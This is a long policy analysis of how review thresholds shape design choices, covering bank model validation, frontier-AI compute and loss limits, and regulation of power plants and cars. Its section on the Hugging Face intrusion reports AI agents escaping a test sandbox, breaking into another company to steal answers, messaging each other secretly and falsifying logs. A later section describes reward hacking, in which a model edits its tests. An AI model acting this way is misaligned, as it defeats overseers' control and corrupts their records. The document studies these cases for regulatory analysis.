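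Only the fourth policy creates a large incentive. It is most plausible for an important model that the bank still validates fully, such as one that decides who gets credit. But a bank would take a considerable risk by using an unreviewed language model for that job. US law requires lenders to give applicants specific reasons for refusing credit, and a language model may produce a convincing reason that had nothing to do with the decision.

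The number of banks that have adopted each policy is unknown. Several advisers have urged banks to keep reviewing generative AI, but their advice is weak evidence of what banks do. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that banks are still obliged to deal with the risks even without guidance. An opinion article in American Banker similarly warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests and challenges these systems.

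Banks' internal policies may matter more than any of this advice. A bank that spent 15 years building a validation department under SR 11-7 already has a definition of a model, an approval process and staff. If its policy covers language models, the bank must keep validating them until someone changes the policy. The people best placed to propose that change often work in the validation department, which would have less work as a result.

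A rise in banks' use of generative AI after April 2026 would be hard to interpret. Nichols said examiners had often judged banks' AI under the old guidance, which predated generative AI. If language models were harder to validate than classifiers under that guidance, review costs may have been pushing banks toward classifiers before the change. Some banks that switched afterwards would then be adopting the design they had already wanted. Under the counterfactual test, their switch would be the end of an old substitution effect rather than evidence of a new one.

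Nichols's account therefore complicates both sides' arguments. It suggests that review rules influence which designs banks choose, which supports the third premise, but also that the exclusion may have removed a distortion. No public source documents a bank replacing a classifier with a language model because of the exclusion.

### What examiners can still ask

Bank examiners have continued to ask about generative AI. *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), citing Reuters, reports that they had begun raising AI in routine examinations by June 2026. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top US regulators were questioning banks about advanced models, including about Chinese technology, the use of AI agents in cyber defence and banks' ability to control autonomous systems. These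 questions concern security and stability, so a bank could answer all of them well without measuring how many fraud complaints its sorting tool misses.

A framework that OCC (2026) gave its examiners in November comes closer to that kind of question. OCC follows an executive order in calling AI "super intelligence", but means the same technologies. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic systems because the April guidance already covers the others. OCC suggests that banks classify uses of AI by their possible consequences, the power given to the system and the degree of human oversight, instead of by how sophisticated the technology is. OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

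A review trigger based on those factors would apply equally to the classifier and the prompted language model if both sorted the same complaints with the same human oversight. It would also apply to the fixed list of danger words. The bank would have little to gain from changing the technology, though it could still reduce the review required by adding a person who approves the results.

Under the OCC framework, a bank may assess each use before release and again after a material change, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The bank may also reconsider privacy when the model, provider, data or purpose changes. Some principles of model risk management "may be instructive" for validation, but a bank may adapt them for systems that change often or give different answers to the same question.

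The repeated "may" is deliberate. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) explains that the framework creates no enforceable standards and that OCC does not expect banks to use it to assess themselves. Still, a bank that knows what its examiners are reading will probably prepare answers. Generative AI would be a poor choice for a bank that wanted to avoid review altogether, since it is the technology examiners are most curious about.

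State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). Many of these banks are below the $30 billion guide, so they may get more questions about AI from state examiners than they would under the federal guidance.

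Supervisors may nevertheless find it harder to act on what they learn. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged federal regulators to withdraw recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. State attorneys general have also asked Congress to take the opposite approach to the federal agencies' exclusions, Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Banks have less reason to spend money on answering examiners' questions well if examiners rarely penalise bad answers.

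### Validating a vendor's model

A bank that buys a model often cannot see its code, training data or method. Under the April guidance, the bank should still validate it, using its own staff or outside help. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say sound practice is to understand the model's design, development data and performance, then monitor whether it remains accurate and suitable. If the bank customises the product, for example by changing the score at which a complaint goes to a specialist, it should document and justify the adjustment.

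The bank can test a good deal without access to the tool's internals. For a complaint-sorting tool, it could have two employees independently label the same recent complaints, none of which the vendor has seen, and compare the tool's answers with their labels and with the results of a simple search for danger words. If the search does almost as well, the bank may not need the tool.

The bank could also alter complaints to see whether the answers change when they shouldn't. A report of a stolen card should get the same priority even if the customer misspells "fraud" or has a different name. These tests can reveal unfair treatment without access to the model's internals, though they can't explain the cause.

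Tools are harder to test on rare types of complaint. If a tool correctly flags all 300 discrimination complaints in a random sample, the bank can be about 95% confident that the tool misses fewer than 1% of them. A tool that missed 1% would have only a 4.9% chance of getting all 300 right, since 0.99 to the power of 300 is 0.049. If discrimination accounts for 2% of complaints, the bank would need to label about 15,000 complaints to find 300. A small bank might not receive that many in several years.

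After release, the bank needs to check complaints the tool marked as routine, because no specialist would otherwise look at them. Suppose the tool marks 10,000 complaints as routine in a month. Staff read 300 of them at random and find three that are serious. The best estimate is that the tool missed 100 serious complaints, but the true number could plausibly be from about 20 to 290. Checking only the complaints the tool flagged would reveal its false alarms but not the serious complaints it missed.

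These tests work equally well on a vendor's language model, although the model guidance does not require them. Their results hold only until the vendor changes the model, which it may do without notice. The tests also can't show whether several of the bank's tools rely on the same underlying model. If the bank's complaint sorter and fraud detector share one, they might fail on the same cases.

Separate third-party guidance applies to the purchase whatever technology the vendor uses. In September 2026, the agencies proposed replacing their 2023 version with a less prescriptive one. Banks would remain liable for what their vendors do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The proposal is non-binding, like the agencies' other guidance, and is open for comment until 16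 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

Liability gives a bank a reason to test a vendor's tool, but it doesn't make the vendor cooperate. Regulators acknowledged this when they proposed closer oversight of core providers, the companies that run banks' main account systems. They said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them (Campbell, 2026, *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers*). A small bank may be unable to switch to a more open supplier because moving all its accounts would cost far more than validating one model.

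### How much AI banks buy

Buying AI is common, at least in the UK. In *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority reported that outside suppliers provided a third of AI uses at the firms they surveyed, up from 17% in 2022. The survey included insurers and other financial companies as well as banks.

The increase is not evidence that firms were avoiding review. It happened before US regulators excluded generative AI, and UK regulators had made no such exclusion. Firms also had good commercial reasons to buy models. Few could afford to train a large language model, and the survey's publishers expected third-party use to grow as models became more complex and outsourcing became cheaper.

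The survey offers better evidence about the quality of review. Some 46% of firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators linked the lack of understanding largely to third-party models. Buying a tool can therefore make a firm's review less thorough, even if the firm did not buy it to avoid review. This matters for safety but would not count as substitution.

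### The UK and the EU

The UK's model risk principles make it harder for a bank to choose a design that they don't cover. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, put them into effect in May 2024 for banks that have permission to use their own models to calculate capital. As under SR 11-7, banks are expected to keep a model inventory, have models independently validated and assign clear responsibility. But under the UK principles a model's output can be qualitative as well as quantitative, so a language model that only sorts complaints into categories could qualify. The regulator also expects banks to consider applying the relevant controls to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions.

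EU rules on capital models are stricter. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 529/2014, a bank needs its supervisor's permission for a material change to its model and must notify the supervisor of lesser ones. Banks hold capital to absorb losses, and some use internal models to work out how much they need. A change that makes loans look safer lets the bank hold less capital, so it has a reason to prefer optimistic models.

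One of the regulation's tests for credit models depends on the size of a change's effect. As adopted in 2014, the test treated a change as material if it cut the bank's total risk-weighted credit exposures by at least 1.5%, or cut the exposures covered by the model by at least 15%. Risk-weighting counts a risky loan more heavily than a safe one. Suppose a bank has €100 billion of risk-weighted credit exposures, and its mortgage model covers €8 billion of them. A change to that model would be material, and so need permission, if it removed at least €1.2 billion, or 15% of the €8 billion. The bank could not avoid this test by changing the parameters by hand instead of retraining the model. Other tests in the regulation depend on the type of change, such as a new definition of default.

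Differences between countries could help show whether the US exclusion affects design. An international bank might sort complaints in New York and London, with the same vendors available in each city. If it moved to a language model in New York soon after April 2026 but kept its classifier in London, and had no other reason to treat the two offices differently, that would be good evidence of substitution. But many international banks prefer a single policy for all their offices. A bank that applied the UK principles everywhere would have to validate the language model in New York too, so the US exclusion would save it nothing.

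## Training-compute thresholds for frontier AI models

Device and bank regulators decide what to review mainly by what a product is and what it does. Lawmakers who wanted to regulate the most capable general-purpose models, often called frontier models, instead set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. A developer takes on extra duties when its model exceeds the threshold.

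Training-compute thresholds are based on scaling laws, the observation that models generally perform better when developers train them with more compute. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls these thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". They are imprecise partly because developers can make a model more capable in several ways that require little or no extra training compute.

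### What the laws count and require

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations (FLOP). The total includes pretraining, the first and largest stage, in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. It also includes fine-tuning, generating artificial training data, and anything else the developer does before release to make the model more capable. The developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which subjects its developer to the same extra duties.

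California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The definition in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good answers and completed tasks) or other material modification. New York and Illinois use California's definition, according to Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026). New York's law originally covered some models trained on a stronger model's answers, but the state removed that provision in March 2026.

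| Law | Training compute | Annual revenue | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Any | Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents |
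| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million for the strictest duties | Similar to California's, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to require audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, while California and the EU's code of practice base their deadlines on severity, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. California's usual deadline is 15 days.

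Staying below the compute threshold saves a developer more in the EU than in California, because EU law requires the developer to test the model and reduce its risks, while California's SB 53 mostly requires it to publish what it does. According to a California State Assembly analysis, SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

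California also requires developers to publish a new transparency report when they release a "substantially modified" frontier model, according to National Law Review. This applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a large change to a model below that limit needs no report.

### Modifying another company's model

In July 2025, the European Commission published guidelines on when a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model (a "downstream modifier") takes on the duties of a model provider. The main test is whether the modification used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

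Suppose a vendor trained its model with 5 × 10^25 operations. The one-third threshold is then about 1.7 × 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10^24 operations has used 2% of the original compute, far below the threshold. Prompting and retrieval use no training compute, so the clinic in the earlier examples could rewrite its prompt as often as it liked without getting closer to the threshold. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were large enough to meet it.

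The EU threshold for a significant modification is one-third of the compute used to train the original model. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is about 3.3 × 10^25. A company that used 2 × 10^25 operations to modify that model would stay below the threshold. If it used the same amount to train a new model from scratch, EU law would presume that the new model posed systemic risk, even though the modified one would probably be more capable. The European Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could still decide that such a modification was significant.

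If the original model poses systemic risk and a modifier doesn't know and can't estimate how much compute the vendor used to train it, the modifier's threshold is a third of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the first example, this is a fifth of what the modifier's threshold would otherwise have been. Vendors usually keep their training figures secret, so many modifiers may have to use the lower threshold.

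If the original provider trains its model further, even after release, the Commission still considers it the same model. The one-third test does not apply, and the provider's existing duties continue to cover the model as it changes. A provider therefore cannot shed its duties by presenting a heavily retrained model as a small modification of an old one.

California has no equivalent of the one-third rule. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train the model. A company that downloaded a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and fine-tuned it with 10^25 would not qualify, regardless of the modified model's capabilities.

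### Four ways to gain capability below a limit

Pistillo and Villalobos examined four techniques that could let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a compute limit. When they wrote in early 2025, the US limit of 10^26 operations came from an executive order that President Trump has since revoked.

The simplest way to avoid a compute threshold is to continue training an existing model. Fine-tuning typically uses less than 1% of the original compute and mostly adjusts abilities the model already has. But a developer could take a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and train it on general text with another 4 × 10^25. Neither run exceeds 10^26, though together they reach 1.2 × 10^26. The executive order did not specify whether to add the two runs together.

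To distinguish this kind of retraining from ordinary fine-tuning, Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how much extra training makes a detectable difference. They used a scaling law in which a model's error on test text is proportional to C^(−0.15), where C is training compute. Because the error varies randomly by about 1%, they treated a 2% reduction as detectable. That reduction requires multiplying compute by 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, a 14.4% increase, so they recommended counting fine-tuning once it exceeded 15% of the original compute. But they also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% of the original compute.

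A second technique is to reuse a stronger model. In knowledge distillation, a large "teacher" model produces answers and a smaller "student" model learns to imitate them. In one set of cited experiments, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. Other examples cut compute by a factor of ten or even fifty. In a related technique called kickstarting, the student can outperform its teacher.

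The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, which would include the answers a teacher model generates to train a student model. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether the compute used to train the teacher also counted. If it doesn't, a developer could produce a highly capable student with a low official compute total. The teacher's safety tests might still reveal some of the student's risks, but the student could lose safeguards that its teacher had.

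In model expansion, a developer makes a trained model larger, for example by adding layers, and then continues training it. The larger model keeps what the smaller one learned, so the developer doesn't have to start again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that this saves between 20% and 76% of the compute.

The fourth technique uses more computation when the model answers a question. A model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation per answer could replace about 99% of the training compute. They estimated larger reductions in mathematics and coding, but these required at least 100,000 times more computation per answer.

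The table applies their estimates to a model that would otherwise need 10^26 operations.

| Technique | Estimated saving | Training compute needed instead |
|---|---|---|
| Reusing a stronger model | Up to about 90% | As little as 10^25 |
| Model expansion | 20% to 76% | 2.4 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 |
| More computation per answer | About 99% | About 10^24 |

These figures are rough. They come from experiments not designed to measure such savings, as Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge, and a saving on a small model may not apply to a frontier model.

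The last technique also makes every answer more expensive. If an ordinary answer costs one cent, an answer that uses 100 to 1,000 times more computation costs $1 to $10. That would be too much for a free chatbot with millions of users, but very little for a criminal who needs one working cyberattack. A training-compute threshold does not count this spending.

The EU and California now count a developer's own fine-tuning, which largely closes the first gap. None of the laws counts the computation a model uses to answer customers' questions.

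### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers have since put much more effort into techniques that compute thresholds measure poorly. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning. This timing fits the prediction that capability can rise quickly without a matching increase in pretraining, though it does not prove that these techniques caused the acceleration.

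On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

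A second Chinese report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), describes the figure as the compute for a single training run. California law counts later training along with the original run, so a model's legal total could be higher. But McCandlish also said that lowering the limit would bring more Claude models under regulation, which suggests that many of them are below 10^26 on the legal count too.

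A model below that limit is not a frontier model under California law, so its developer does not have to publish a transparency report for it. Anthropic would still have company-wide duties if it had trained any other model above the limit. The EU's systemic-risk duties could also apply to the same Claude model if its training compute was above 10^25 floating-point operations.

### Efficiency and deliberate avoidance

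Efficient training can keep a model below a training-compute threshold even if its developer never thought about the law. Under the counterfactual test, this does not count as substitution.

For Anthropic, efficiency is the more convincing explanation. Pistillo and Villalobos cite an estimate of about $100 million for training a model with 10^26 operations, so halving the compute would save about $50 million. The maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, according to an analysis published by the California Legislature. Complying with the law may cost more than the penalty, but a developer has a strong reason to train efficiently anyway.

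Anthropic also chose to publish the information, although McCandlish said doing so put it at a competitive disadvantage. Since June 2026, the company has recommended a limit that would cover more of its models. A company trying to keep its models from being regulated would be unlikely to do either.

There is no public evidence that any developer has deliberately kept a model below a compute limit. Pistillo and Villalobos describe ways a developer could do so, and quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a limit encourages companies to optimise their models to fall below it.

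If developers were deliberately staying under the EU's limit, there might be many models trained with just below 10^25 floating-point operations and few just above it, with no similar gap before the rule. Outsiders cannot check for this gap reliably because developers keep most of their training totals secret, and Anthropic's disclosure suggests that public estimates can be too inaccurate to use instead. An internal plan to shrink a training run to avoid the law would be stronger evidence than a gap.

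A company that has already crossed California's 10^26 limit has less reason to keep its next model below it. Its company-wide duties apply either way, so a smaller model avoids only the duties that attach to the individual model, such as its transparency report. A company whose largest model would only just exceed a limit has more reason to stay below it, especially in the EU, where crossing the limit brings testing duties.

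### The Hugging Face intrusion

In June and July 2026, AI agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test exploited a software flaw to reach the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to try to steal the answers to the test. About 1,200 agents found a message board where they could leave each other secret messages, and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

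At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. "Threshold" could refer to the law's compute limit or to its definition of a reportable incident. A developer must report only when both apply.

The text of the law, which appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

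1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

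The intrusion did not fit the first three categories. There is no report that it killed or injured anyone, and it did not cause catastrophic harm. Before passing the bill, the legislature had narrowed some of the categories to incidents that caused actual harm. An earlier draft might have covered a loss of control that hurt nobody.

The fourth category is more debatable because the agents falsified logs. The intrusion began during an evaluation, but that evaluation tested cybersecurity skills and was not designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the incident did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, while a critic could reply that it did, because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack and hid part of their activity.

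IT之家 reports a different explanation from McCandlish, who said that relying on the 10^26 limit alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If the agents used a model below that limit, none of the four categories could apply, because each one concerns a frontier model or a risk from one. But McCandlish said that Anthropic does not know other developers' training figures, and OpenAI has not published a total that would show whether the model was below the limit.

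A spokesperson for the state's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law does not aim to make AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. On that reading, the law's definition of an incident excluded the intrusion even if the model was above the 10^26 compute limit. The limit may also have excluded it. Lowering the limit without changing the definition would probably not have made the incident reportable, unless the state interpreted the fourth category more broadly.

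Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said that no frontier company had met the law's thresholds when it passed in 2025. If she was referring to compute, her statement conflicts with an Epoch AI estimate, cited by the Center for Data Innovation, that xAI's Grok 3 had exceeded 10^26 in February of that year.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes the intrusion would have been covered by SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed. OpenAI has also asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*, 2026). In November, the state recommended broader incident reporting and independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Broader reporting would address the intrusion more directly than a lower compute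 threshold.

### Limits based on pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use pretraining loss to help control the pace of development. Each company could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

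Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the one that came next. If p is always 1/4, the loss is about 1.39. If the model improves and p rises to 1/2, the loss falls to about 0.69, so lower is better. Researchers often convert loss to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Perplexity is 4 in the first example and 2 in the second.

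Loss has an advantage over compute because it accounts for better algorithms. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a tenth of the operations, the model may fall below a compute limit, but its loss stays the same, so a loss limit would still apply.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's own results for 13 models on a fixed set of text from the company's codebase. From 2022 to early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After February 2026 it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times faster. The annual improvement in perplexity rose from about 2% to 14%.

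These figures also weaken an earlier argument that compute limits would fail. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) said that pretraining might be "hitting a wall" as companies turned to reasoning during use. Companies did adopt reasoning, but OpenAI's pretraining later improved faster than before. The loss data don't separate the effect of extra compute from that of better methods.

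Kaplan welcomed the proposal but raised three objections. The first is that pretraining loss does not measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning. The figures Kaplan used appear in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
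| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 would have reached a loss limit at about the same time, even though their scores differ by 15.5 points. A limit could also have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing o3, the more capable model. The scores come from Anthropic's internal measure, but the mismatch between loss and capability does not depend on their exact values, because reinforcement learning takes place after pretraining.

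Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. For example, a company might leave a certain kind of text out of pretraining and teach it to the model later. A monitor would then measure a higher loss on that text, though the finished model might be just as capable. An agreed test and a rule about what counts as pretraining could make this harder.

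The third objection is closest to the substitution effect. If companies limited only pretraining, they might put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce behaviour that developers did not intend. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks in training environments and receives a reward when it succeeds. If an environment rewards the model whenever a program passes its tests, but a flaw lets the model edit those tests, training may teach it to cheat instead of writing a correct program. Anthropic has thousands of training environments, and Kaplan says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

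If a loss limit caused such a shift, it would be an example of escape, because companies would have moved from a restricted form of training to one at least as risky. For now, this is a prediction. Developers were already expanding reinforcement learning when no loss limit existed, so a further increase would not be enough to show that the limit had caused it. Researchers would need to know how much reinforcement learning the companies would have used without the limit.

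Pachocki's proposal also allows for other measurements alongside loss. Kaplan recommends measuring the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Companies would find a combined limit harder to avoid by shifting effort between stages of training, but they would have to agree on more tests and keep them reliable as models changed.

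### Keeping or lowering compute limits

Training compute remains useful because developers can estimate it before they build a model. A capability test requires a model to test, and by then the developer may already have spent $100 million on training. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider this advantage, as well as how simple a definition is and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute is simple to define, but outsiders can verify a total only with access to records that companies usually keep private.

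A compute threshold can also spare small developers from rules intended for a few large companies. LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that thresholds help keep regulation proportionate and narrow, but accepts that governments need to update them. According to IT之家, McCandlish argues that compute is a less accurate guide to progress than outsiders expected, but still considers it an important foundation for AI research and development.

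Critics argue that the thresholds are becoming inaccurate. The Center for Data Innovation cites an Epoch AI projection that about 30 notable models will exceed 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Some of these may be well behind the frontier by then, while efficient frontier models may stay below the threshold. The think tank wants Congress to order a federal definition based on capabilities, which officials would update regularly.

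Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which would match the EU's threshold and cover more of Anthropic's own models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

A lower limit would address the problem only temporarily. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that algorithms become about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, after about 15 months developers could reach the same capability with a tenth of the compute, which would cancel the effect of lowering the limit tenfold. Regulators would have to lower the limit repeatedly or combine it with another measure.

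In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means shaping rules to benefit the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks was objecting to Anthropic's support for state regulation, and he blamed the company for state rules that he said were harming startups. Anthropic proposed a lower limit after this, and the same objection could apply to that proposal, since a large company can spread the cost of compliance over much more revenue than a small competitor can.

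The details of the proposal weaken Sacks's objection. It applies to large developers, for which California's threshold is $500 million in annual revenue, so most startups would not face the new duties. Anthropic also expects to bear more of the burden than most rivals. His objection would be stronger if legislators lowered the compute threshold for every developer, or if the rules became so expensive that only the largest companies could afford to grow past $500 million. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to make its first recommendations on the definitions.

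### When developers retest their own models

Several developers have published safety frameworks with their own triggers for new tests. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment when a model's "effective compute" had grown at least fourfold since the last one. Effective compute adjusts for better algorithms, so if a developer doubled its training compute and also made its training twice as efficient, effective compute would rise fourfold, while the total counted under legal thresholds would only double. The policy also required an assessment once six months of improvements from fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated.

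In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to re-evaluate its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies therefore recognised that a model could need new tests without a large new training run.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework relied less on quantities. It covered new frontier models, as well as updates and distilled models with unexpectedly large gains in capability. OpenAI might also have to retest an existing model if it significantly changed how it offered the model, such as by adding a major feature or letting customers fine-tune it, and the old safety reports no longer applied. This could include a model that was given new tools without further training. OpenAI would decide whether a change was significant enough.

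## Evidence from other industries that firms redesign products to avoid review

No published study appears to have measured how AI developers change their designs when review costs change. Researchers would need similar teams that faced different review costs, and records of the designs each team considered and rejected.

The closest work on AI either describes how developers think about risk or predicts what companies could do. *The Perils of Agency* (2026) reports interviews with 35 IBM developers about what made them notice the risks of AI agents, want to reduce them and feel able to. All of them worked for one company with its own AI Ethics Board, so the interviews could not show what these teams would have done if reviews were cheaper. Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could release an educational tool as a general-purpose model, because the EU's AI Act sets stricter requirements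 for high-risk systems, which include many uses of AI in education. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that if regulators set a threshold for modifications, developers could keep their changes just below it.

Other industries have a longer record than AI. Economists have measured how carmakers, medical device companies and owners of polluting plants responded to regulatory costs, and official investigators have obtained Boeing's internal emails.

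### Plants that put off upgrades

New Source Review, a programme under the US Clean Air Act, sets conditions for large fixed sources of pollution (National Academies, *Regulatory Overview*). It requires new power plants to install expensive pollution controls but exempted plants that already existed. An existing plant loses its exemption if its owner makes a "major modification". *Still Your Grandfather's Boiler* (Bialek-Gregory, Gregory and colleagues, 2025) reports that the programme still imposes costly sulphur dioxide controls on new boilers but not on existing ones.

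Once an owner modifies part of a plant, the whole plant has to meet the standards for new plants. Suppose an upgrade costs $10 million and would save $15 million in fuel. If upgrading also means installing $100 million of pollution controls, the owner will probably keep the old boiler.

List, Millimet and McHone (2004) found in *The Unintended Disincentive in the Clean Air Act* that a stricter rule under the Act slowed modifications to plants but did little to hasten the closure of old, dirty ones. They examined more than 2,500 decisions about modifying plants and more than 2,200 about closing them. They used propensity score matching, which estimates how likely each plant was to face the stricter rule, given its characteristics, and then compares plants that faced it with similar plants that did not. Matching accounts only for measured differences between plants, so an unmeasured difference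 could explain part of the result.

Bushnell and Wolfram (2012), in *Enforcement of vintage differentiated regulations*, compared coal-fired power plants that faced different risks of enforcement. According to a law review article by Gremillion, that risk became much more visible when the Clinton administration brought complaints against 32 utilities, alleging that they had failed to report repairs and improvements that triggered review. Bushnell and Wolfram found that the risk of enforcement reduced spending on plant and equipment but had no discernible effect on operating costs or fuel efficiency. In a 2006 draft, they also found suggestive evidence that plants stayed in operation longer in areas with the strictest environmental rules.

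Both studies support the premises that the rule treated similar plants differently (premise 1) and that the cost was large enough to matter (premise 2), but they only partly support premise 3. Review costs changed what owners did, but neither study found that owners had switched to another technology that did the same job without review. Owners mostly postponed changes, which is called freezing in the worked example. If the government's allegations were correct, some owners also made changes without reporting them, which is evasion.

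The evidence on harm (premise 4) is mixed. Forgoing upgrades did not measurably reduce plants' fuel efficiency, so the lost upgrades may not have mattered much. But an exempt plant can legally emit more pollution than a modern one, and each extra year it runs adds to the total pollution.

AI developers may find it harder to leave a product unchanged. An owner can keep a coal boiler running for decades, but a clinic may have only a few months before a vendor shuts down the model it depends on. Switching from fine-tuning to prompting would also cost the clinic far less than a new boiler. A review cost that led plant owners to postpone upgrades might therefore lead AI developers to change their designs. However, plant owners' spending fell when they faced the threat of enforcement. A review rule that nobody enforces would give developers little reason to postpone upgrades or change their designs.

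### Heavier cars in Japan

Japanese fuel-economy standards are a clearer case of redesign. The target gets easier in steps as a car's weight increases. From 2001 to 2008, it was 13 km per litre for a car just under 1,520 kg and 10.5 for one at 1,520 kg. Each manufacturer had to meet an average target across its sales, so adding a few kilograms to one model could make compliance easier for the whole company.

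Adding weight helps only if the car reaches the next step. If carmakers are responding to the rule, unusually many cars should be at the weights where a step begins, a pattern economists call bunching.

Ito and Sallee (2014), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, looked for bunching in data on all new cars sold in Japan from 2001 to 2013. They measured it in four stages:

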